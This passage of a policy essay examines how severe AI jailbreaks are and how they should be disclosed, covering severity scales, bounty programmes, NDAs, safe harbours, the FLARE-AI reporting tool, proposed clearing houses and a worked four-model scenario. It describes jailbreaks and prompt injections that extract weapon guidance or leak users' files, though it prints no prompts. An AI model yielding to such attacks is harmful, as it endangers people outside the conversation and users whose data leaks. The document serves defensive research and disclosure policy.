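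A harder problem is deciding which tools count as available. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 cheaply but none for Fable 5, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that when one model refuses, an attacker can move to the next. Leaving a jailbroken Grok out of the existing tools overstates what an attacker gains from jailbreaking another model. Including it is more accurate, but then the weakest safeguards on the market lower the measured severity of jailbreaks for every other model, and each developer can excuse a failure by pointing to a competitor. FAR.AI's separate *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* avoids that excuse by listing attacks that every leading model should withstand.

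### Weak bypasses that combine

An assessor who rates jailbreaks one at a time may miss what they can do together. Suppose one jailbreak gets a model to find a flaw, another gets it to write code that exploits the flaw, and a third gets it to hide the traces. Each might receive a low score because the other two steps would still require an expert, but someone with all three can carry out the whole attack.

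Anthropic allows the level to be raised for linked jailbreaks, which partly answers this objection. But this works only if the assessor knows about the other jailbreaks, and a researcher may have reported them to a different company or to nobody. An assessor who gives one of them a capability gain of 0 and stops there may also never consider the combination. A developer could reduce this risk by re-rating all unfixed jailbreaks together whenever a new one is reported.

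The setting can matter as much as the combination. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. According to Kumari's summary of its advice, Microsoft would judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) likewise argues that measuring a model's capabilities is not enough to assess its real-world impact. A developer cannot know every setting in which customers will use its model, so customers have to assess how their own setting affects severity.

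### Developers who grade themselves

A developer has a commercial interest in a low severity score, since a high one could delay a release or bring renewed government involvement. It also chooses the models for comparison and decides how hard to test them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that developers dispute the severity of outside researchers' findings and alone set the timetable for repairs. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests developers' models, so he has an interest in a larger role for outsiders. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) raises a similar concern, reporting that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who decides.

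Resilient Cyber proposes moving the scale to an independent standards group, preferably OWASP, a non-profit security organisation that is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that OWASP project. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

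Developers can fairly reply that outsiders often lack the evidence to score a bypass. Only the developer can test the model without its safeguards, search its logs for other uses of the technique, or know how soon a fix will be ready. The handling of Fable 5 also suggests that official assessors need published criteria, since the government did not explain in its letter why the bypass was dangerous enough to justify the order.

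Outsiders could still check the most disputed score. To compare a jailbroken answer with the output of public models, they need only the prompts, the software under test and the number of attempts. A developer could give these to an independent laboratory under a confidentiality agreement and publish the laboratory's score beside its own.

### Lessons from CVSS

Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades to discuss how severe a flaw is, but many have also used it to decide what to repair first, and it works badly for that. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A flaw that scores 9.8 may be in a program no attacker can reach, while attackers make daily use of one that scores 6.

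Other systems supply some of the missing information. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that the third version of EPSS can reduce risk as much as a CVSS-based approach with an eighth of the repair work. A US directive has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision method that considers factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw and whether the affected system is exposed.

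The jailbreak scales include discoverability and ease of weaponization as rough predictors of misuse, but neither is evidence that anyone has misused a technique. Developers of hosted models could collect that evidence more easily than most software companies, because every request passes through their servers. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's customer data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks. If it found 400 accounts using a CJS-2 technique and none using a CJS-3 technique, it might reasonably block the lower-rated technique first. Developers of open-weight models could not do this, because they cannot see how people use their models.

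### What a scale for biology would need

Neither jailbreak scale covers biological weapons, and adapting them would take more than changing the examples. Software owners can fix a flaw such as Log4Shell once they know about it, so a method of exploiting it becomes less useful over time. Pathogens can't be countered as quickly, so a dangerous method would remain dangerous after publication. But a scale that measures capability gain relative to what is already public would then assign zero gain to a jailbreak that reveals the method.

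The baseline is also harder to measure. A tester can run attack code on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but cannot safely test instructions for a pathogen by following them. The tester would instead need trials in which novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks, some with a jailbroken model and others with only books and the internet. The difference between the two groups' results would be an estimate of the capability gain.

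A severity scale for biology would give more weight to helping novices than Anthropic's cyber draft, which reserves its highest score for help that reaches expert level. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, by contrast, concerns help to novices. The scale would also need to define breadth differently. In cybersecurity, breadth mainly means the number of targets, but someone who wants to make one weapon needs help with every step, so a biology scale should measure how many steps the jailbreak covers.

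The worst possible outcome would need its own score. Suppose a jailbreak raises a novice's chance of causing an outbreak from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the outbreak would kill a million people. That small gain in capability would cause an average of 1,000 additional deaths per attempt (0.001 × 1,000,000).

Existing scores for biological jailbreaks measure something simpler. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN extended its score to chemical and biological threats by measuring how much forbidden content an answer contains. This can help a developer find gaps in its safeguards, but a long answer copied from a textbook could outscore a short one that solves the hardest step of a process.

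Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists briefs on biosafety thresholds and on reporting tiers for biological safety tests, which could be a starting point for a biology severity scale. Reporting tiers matter because assessors need worked examples to score jailbreaks consistently, but a biological counterpart of the Log4Shell example could help an attacker. The scale would therefore have to limit its most useful examples to vetted assessors, making it harder for everyone else to check a developer's scores.

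## Disclosure: who should be told of a weakness, what and when

A developer can repair a bypass only after learning of it, and the person who finds one often works somewhere else. That person has to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. There are three broad approaches:

- full disclosure: publishing everything at once, so that developers and attackers learn of the weakness at the same moment;
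- coordinated disclosure: telling those who can fix the weakness first, and the public after an agreed time;
- withheld disclosure: keeping the weakness from the public with no end date, even if the developer knows about it.

A private report can change from coordinated to withheld disclosure. If a company asks for 60 days, then another 60, and never agrees to a publication date, the finder has in effect accepted silence. A company that fixes a flaw but never lets the finder speak about it has still withheld it from customers, who might want to know how often its safeguards fail.

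*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes coordinated disclosure as repeatedly asking what to do with information about a weakness and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

### Existence, method and harmful output

A report on a jailbreak can reveal that the jailbreak exists, how it works, and what the model produced once its safeguards failed. Each of these carries a different risk. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several kinds, including data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, and attention hazards, where merely drawing attention to something makes people more likely to pursue it.

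Harmful output can be a data hazard. If a jailbroken model explains how to make a nerve agent, repairing the model does not remove existing copies of the explanation, so a researcher should not publish it even after the repair. The jailbreak method remains dangerous as long as it works on any model. The jailbreak's existence is mostly an attention hazard, since knowing about it may encourage others to look for it, but it is also what a hospital or government most needs to know when choosing a model.

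Some jailbreaks cannot be described in any detail without giving away the method. According to Anthropic, the technique that led to the suspension of Fable 5 was so simple that a one-sentence summary of it is almost a set of instructions.

### The software model

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. A researcher can also go straight to the software's maker, but may need help if the maker doesn't answer. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* and CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* set out how a case proceeds:

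1. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case.
2. It forwards the report to the affected companies as soon as practical.
3. The companies work on a fix during an embargo, a limited period of secrecy. CERT/CC may also tell trusted experts, makers of similar products, and operators of critical infrastructure that it believes to be at risk.
4. It publishes an advisory 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a fix exists. The advisory credits the finder, and CERT/CC also posts statements from companies that disagree with its assessment.

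CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to a technical standard. It does not keep unfixed flaws secret indefinitely because, in its experience, people who see no responsible route to disclosure often publish a flaw to force the company to act. When CERT/CC announced the 45-day rule in 2000, it said it would continue to withhold exploits (code or programs that show how to use a flaw), Government Technology reported. A hospital could therefore learn that its software had a flaw without CERT/CC giving attackers a working tool.

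Hosted models suit this arrangement better than most software in one respect, because their developer can update the service for every user at once. Many servers, by contrast, stayed unpatched long after the Log4Shell flaw became public. But while a software patch often removes a flaw completely, retraining a safety classifier usually just makes a jailbreak less likely to work, and variations of it may still succeed.

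### The argument for publishing at once

Supporters of full disclosure argue from three premises:

1. Someone else will find the flaw anyway.
2. Defenders gain more from publication than attackers do.
3. Secrecy removes the pressure to fix the flaw.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe accept that publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but argue that nobody can assume the same of AI research. Which side benefits more depends on what attackers would have learned anyway, how well they can use the knowledge, and whether defenders have an effective solution they can spread.

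**Rediscovery.** How soon others will find a jailbreak varies enormously. FAR.AI's random searches found universal jailbreaks cheaply for Grok 4.5 but none for Fable 5. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that someone else finds a particular jailbreak. The chance of rediscovery is then:

over 45 days: 1 − 0.9¹·⁵ ≈ 15%

over a year: 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%

The risk that attackers might rediscover a method is a good reason to disclose it eventually, but not to refuse a short embargo, since publishing the method makes it available to them on the first day. A shorter embargo makes sense when the method works on several models, because more people are likely to come across it. It also makes sense when one of those models has open weights, because attackers can then search for the method on their own computers, where no developer can see them.

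**Who gains from publication.** Thousands of organisations may have to install a software patch, and a public advisory is often the only way to reach them all. Only one company has to fix a jailbreak of a hosted model, and the finder can tell that company privately. Publishing the prompts would therefore inform many attackers and hardly any additional defenders.

The case for warning users is stronger for weaknesses that mislead a model than for jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. A prompt injection harms the people who use an assistant, and every business that has built one may want to restrict its permissions. A hospital that has downloaded a backdoored model needs to know which copy to stop using.

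Publishing an attack method helps defenders less when no patch fully fixes the weakness. Even if a fix blocks 99% of attempts with a known technique, attackers can use the published prompts as a starting point for variations. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to give developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, which it defines partly by whether a specific and feasible technical fix exists. It counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but puts most problems with models' behaviour and safeguards in a separate category.

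If an attack works on several companies' models, publishing it once the first company has fixed its model exposes the others. Waiting for every company would let one unresponsive company block publication indefinitely. With an open-weight model, the wait would never end, because no fix reaches the copies people have already downloaded. But publishing a jailbreak that works only on that model would give attackers little, since they can already remove its refusals cheaply by fine-tuning it. Publication is more dangerous if the same prompts also work on a more capable hosted model.

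**Pressure to fix.** There is good evidence that companies ignore some private reports. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he received only an automated reply. Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), describes two usual outcomes. The finder either emails the developer and never hears of the flaw again, or shames the company on social media. Neither outcome ensures that the company fixes the flaw.

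Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that legal fears may be one reason companies don't acknowledge reports. If a company documents a danger and someone later suffers harm, the record could help that person prove negligence. This motive is plausible, but it doesn't show why any particular company failed to reply.

Announcing that a jailbreak exists puts pressure on the company without revealing the prompts. Pressure cannot produce a complete fix if nobody knows how to build one, but it may persuade the company to restrict access or widen its safety margin. If the model's weights are open, pressure can influence only the next release. The argument from pressure therefore supports announcing by a fixed date that a jailbreak exists, but gives little support for publishing the prompts while a hosted model still responds to them.

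### What companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found no reporting channel at 36% of them. Another 40% ran bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, and the rest accepted reports without payment or only listed a contact. Just 18% mentioned AI weaknesses.

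The table shows how many times these policies declared some common kinds of weakness eligible or ineligible.

| Weakness | Eligible | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

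The numbers are small, but companies seem more willing to accept reports of flaws that harm them or their customers than reports of flaws that let a customer harm someone else. Piao and colleagues also note that a company may accept a report of an AI flaw under general rules that don't mention AI. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed prompt-injection flaws even though its policy doesn't discuss them. The data end in August 2025.

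OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty in March 2026 for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. It excludes jailbreaks, although the company periodically runs private campaigns for some, such as those that extract dangerous biological information. It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if they work at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes an injection that works on one attempt in ten, which would still be serious if an attacker sent it to thousands of people.

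### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google gives several reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty programme. Piao and colleagues quote its policy as saying that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a related reason, that such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Google prefers people to report jailbreaks using the buttons inside its products.

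The point about sessions holds for ordinary security, where the usual worry is that one customer will access another's data. But it doesn't apply to a user who extracts instructions for a weapon, because the victims would be people outside the conversation.

In reply to the claim about long-term effort, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Experience supports this for individual techniques. For example, Anthropic's retrained classifier blocks the Amazon method almost every time. Google is probably right that no fix will end jailbreaking, but software companies accept bug reports without expecting to eliminate every bug. Google could reasonably pay only for reports that describe a severe weakness and lead to a specific improvement.

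The buttons are a poor substitute. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could not describe the technique that produced it. They also received no acknowledgement.

### Bounties that require silence

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Anthropic's forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even after they have been fixed. Neither agreement clearly allows a participant to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. CERT/CC, which deals with the same problem in software, advises finders to consider the legal effect of an NDA before they report anything.

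Some secrecy is justified. A participant who published a working jailbreak before the company fixed it could help someone build a weapon, and the model's answers should stay secret for much longer. But an agreement could impose both restrictions and still let the participant say, after a set period, that the jailbreak existed and the company fixed it.

Anthropic's own practice shows that less restrictive terms are possible. Under its policy for ordinary security flaws, quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It later opened a similar channel for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use this channel without an NDA and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. But Anthropic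 doesn't pay for these reports, so a skilled researcher may have to choose between being paid and being free to warn others.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between biology and hacking to outside pressure after the suspension of Fable 5. The risks may also partly explain it, because a published method for making a pathogen stays dangerous. That justifies stricter secrecy about biological output, but not a permanent ban on saying that a safeguard failed.

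### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish or sue researchers who test a system in good faith. Researchers want one because looking for jailbreaks usually means asking for forbidden content, which breaks the terms of service. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who expose flaws. An account ban is enough to stop the work, although a lawsuit is more frightening.

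In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. Getting a model to give biased or dangerous answers may not involve breaking into anything, so it doesn't fit easily within a policy about computer intrusion.

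HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it promises to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised;
- refrain from legal action;
- exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service;
- support them if someone else makes a legal claim over authorised research.

The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose a start-up builds a medical assistant on another developer's model and adopts the safe harbour. A researcher who jailbreaks the assistant may still be breaking the model developer's rules, and that developer has made no such promise. The promise also covers only research done in good faith, and HackerOne gives extortion as an example of research that is not.

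Companies with more developed policies already offer more protection. Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI weaknesses and 18% of the others.

Legal protection for people who report weaknesses is patchy. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for security researchers who use AI models in their work. France protects people who report flaws in good faith but, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, only if they report to the state's cybersecurity agency and no one else. Someone who also told the affected developers might therefore lose that protection.

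### Flaw reports and FLARE-AI

In 2025, 34 researchers proposed a system for reporting AI flaws, modelled on practice in software security. Longpre and Appel summarise its parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: a standard report, disclosure programmes with safe harbours at each developer, and a central body that passes reports to everyone affected. The report would state which system has the flaw, when it appeared, how to reproduce it and which policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, the finder should also measure how often the bad answer appears, since a single screenshot doesn't show whether a prompt works every time or once in a thousand attempts.

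The researchers wanted programmes to cover safety problems as well as security flaws. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute says they also urged governments to favour systems with outside testing when buying AI.

FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, puts part of the proposal into practice. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had 53 fields and another seven. Only two systems asked whether the finder had already gone public or was about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first.

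Someone who uses FLARE-AI goes through these steps:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the software directs the finder to the proper authorities, because merely possessing or sending such evidence may be a crime.
2. The form shows only the questions relevant to the answers so far. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
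3. The software suggests developers, security agencies and public databases that should receive the report. The finder can change the selection.
4. It produces a report that other software can read. The finder can download it or have FLARE-AI send it, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy by default.

The last step does not fully work yet. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations were receiving reports when the system launched. Longpre and colleagues have also not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

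Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. With 12 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²). A finder could reduce the risk by sending the method only to developers who can repair the flaw, and a summary to the other recipients.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes in two stages. They want developers to make four changes immediately:

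- limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful output, with exceptions for warning governments and other affected developers;
- publish the criteria they use to judge severity, and ideally let finders appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm;
- regularly share jailbreaks and defences with one another.

Developers could adopt most of these measures with few resources. Frontier Model Forum members already have an information-sharing agreement, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use it.

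In the second stage, an independent clearing house would receive reports, verify finders' identities and grade severity by a common standard. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help finders publish their findings and would pay them from a fund supplied by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long repairs took, figures that no outsider can now determine.

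A clearing house would handle unresponsive companies better than a routing tool, because it could set a publication date and negotiate for a finder who has no contacts. But it would also hold a collection of working attacks on the most capable models, which would make it an obvious target for thieves. And if developers' contributions paid for its staff, the developers might gain influence over its grades.

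A channel for reporting jailbreaks would probably receive far too many reports. Google says in *Expanding Transparency* that it now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, as people use AI to find flaws and write them up. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, Google stopped accepting reports on its open-source products on 1 October 2026 because most automated submissions were invalid. Invalid jailbreak reports could take even more work to reject, since a chemist may have to read a long answer to decide whether it is dangerous or nonsense. Identity checks would reduce the number of reports but could exclude people who need to stay anonymous.

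### Changes since August 2026

Gold Eagle, a US government clearing house created under an executive order, handles software flaws that AI tools discover. Its stated purpose doesn't extend to jailbreaks, which are flaws in the AI model itself. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the clearing house checks reports, removes duplicates and discloses flaws through a platform at Carnegie Mellon, with the Treasury, the Department of War and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge.

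Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts considered the government's promises for Gold Eagle overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to repair first. A CISA official said in late October that the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and would use AI to sort them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Its success or failure at that volume will be useful evidence for anyone planning a similar body for jailbreaks. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible role in the White House's newer AI security task force.

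Companies have mostly improved their arrangements for ordinary software flaws. Google will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December that earn at least $10,000, after waiting at least 30 days from the repair. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for an exceptional security flaw, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Its programme can work well, as when researchers reached one of the company's private code repositories and reported how they had done it, and the flaws were repaired (Rai, *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*).

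The Frontier Model Forum's draft severity scale may make jailbreak reports easier to compare, but it doesn't provide a place to send them. In November NIST published the results of a workshop at which participants recommended common reporting formats and coordinated information sharing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. None of the changes since August gives someone who finds a biological jailbreak a new public channel for reporting it.

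### One bypass, four models

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers about chemical weapons. It works on three hosted models, from companies A, B and C, and on an open-weight model, D. Company A pays for reports but requires a permanent NDA. Company B accepts reports without an NDA. Company C excludes jailbreaks and offers only a general email address. Thousands of people have downloaded D.

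| Approach | What she does | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Publishes the prompts on the first day | Everyone learns at once, and all three hosted models stay exposed until their developers respond |
| Company A's bounty | Signs the NDA and reports to A | A can fix its model and may pay her, but the others may never learn of the flaw |
| The CERT/CC model | Reports to all four developers, directly or through CERT/CC, with a 45-day deadline | Each developer has time to respond, and an advisory follows even if C does nothing |
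| FLARE-AI | Fills in one form and selects the four developers | The report reaches those that have agreed to receive it, and she sends the downloaded copy to the rest |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house | Verifies her identity and submits once | All affected developers and the relevant agencies learn together, and she can publish with credit after the embargo |

If she joins A's programme before warning B and C, the NDA may prevent her from warning them, so she should read the terms before submitting anything. To stay free to warn them, she would probably have to report to A outside the programme and give up the payment. Her tests may also have broken the rules of all three hosted services, and a safe harbour would protect her only at companies that have adopted one.

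Using the CERT/CC model, she sends all four developers the method and its success rate on the same day, with the most dangerous parts of the answers removed. By day 45, A and B have blocked the technique and C has not replied. She announces that a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons affected all four models, that A and B have fixed it, and that C has not responded. She leaves out the prompts because they still work on C's model. C's customers now know to ask the company what it is doing.

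In her announcement, she also tells businesses that run D to put classifiers around their copies, but they cannot check whether those classifiers stop a technique they have never seen. She could give the technique privately to operators who prove their identity, though it might leak. D's developer can improve the next version, but anyone who wants to misuse the current one can keep it. Since D will never be safe, she doesn't have to wait for a fix before describing the technique. If C repairs its model on day 80, she could then publish a general account of the technique to help other developers test their safeguards.

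Her decision would be different if she had found a prompt injection that made assistants built on all four models leak their users' files. Those at risk would include every business that had built such an assistant, too many for her to contact privately. If C still had not answered by day 45, she would have good reason to publish enough detail for those businesses to cut off the assistants' access to sensitive files, even though some attackers would learn from it too.
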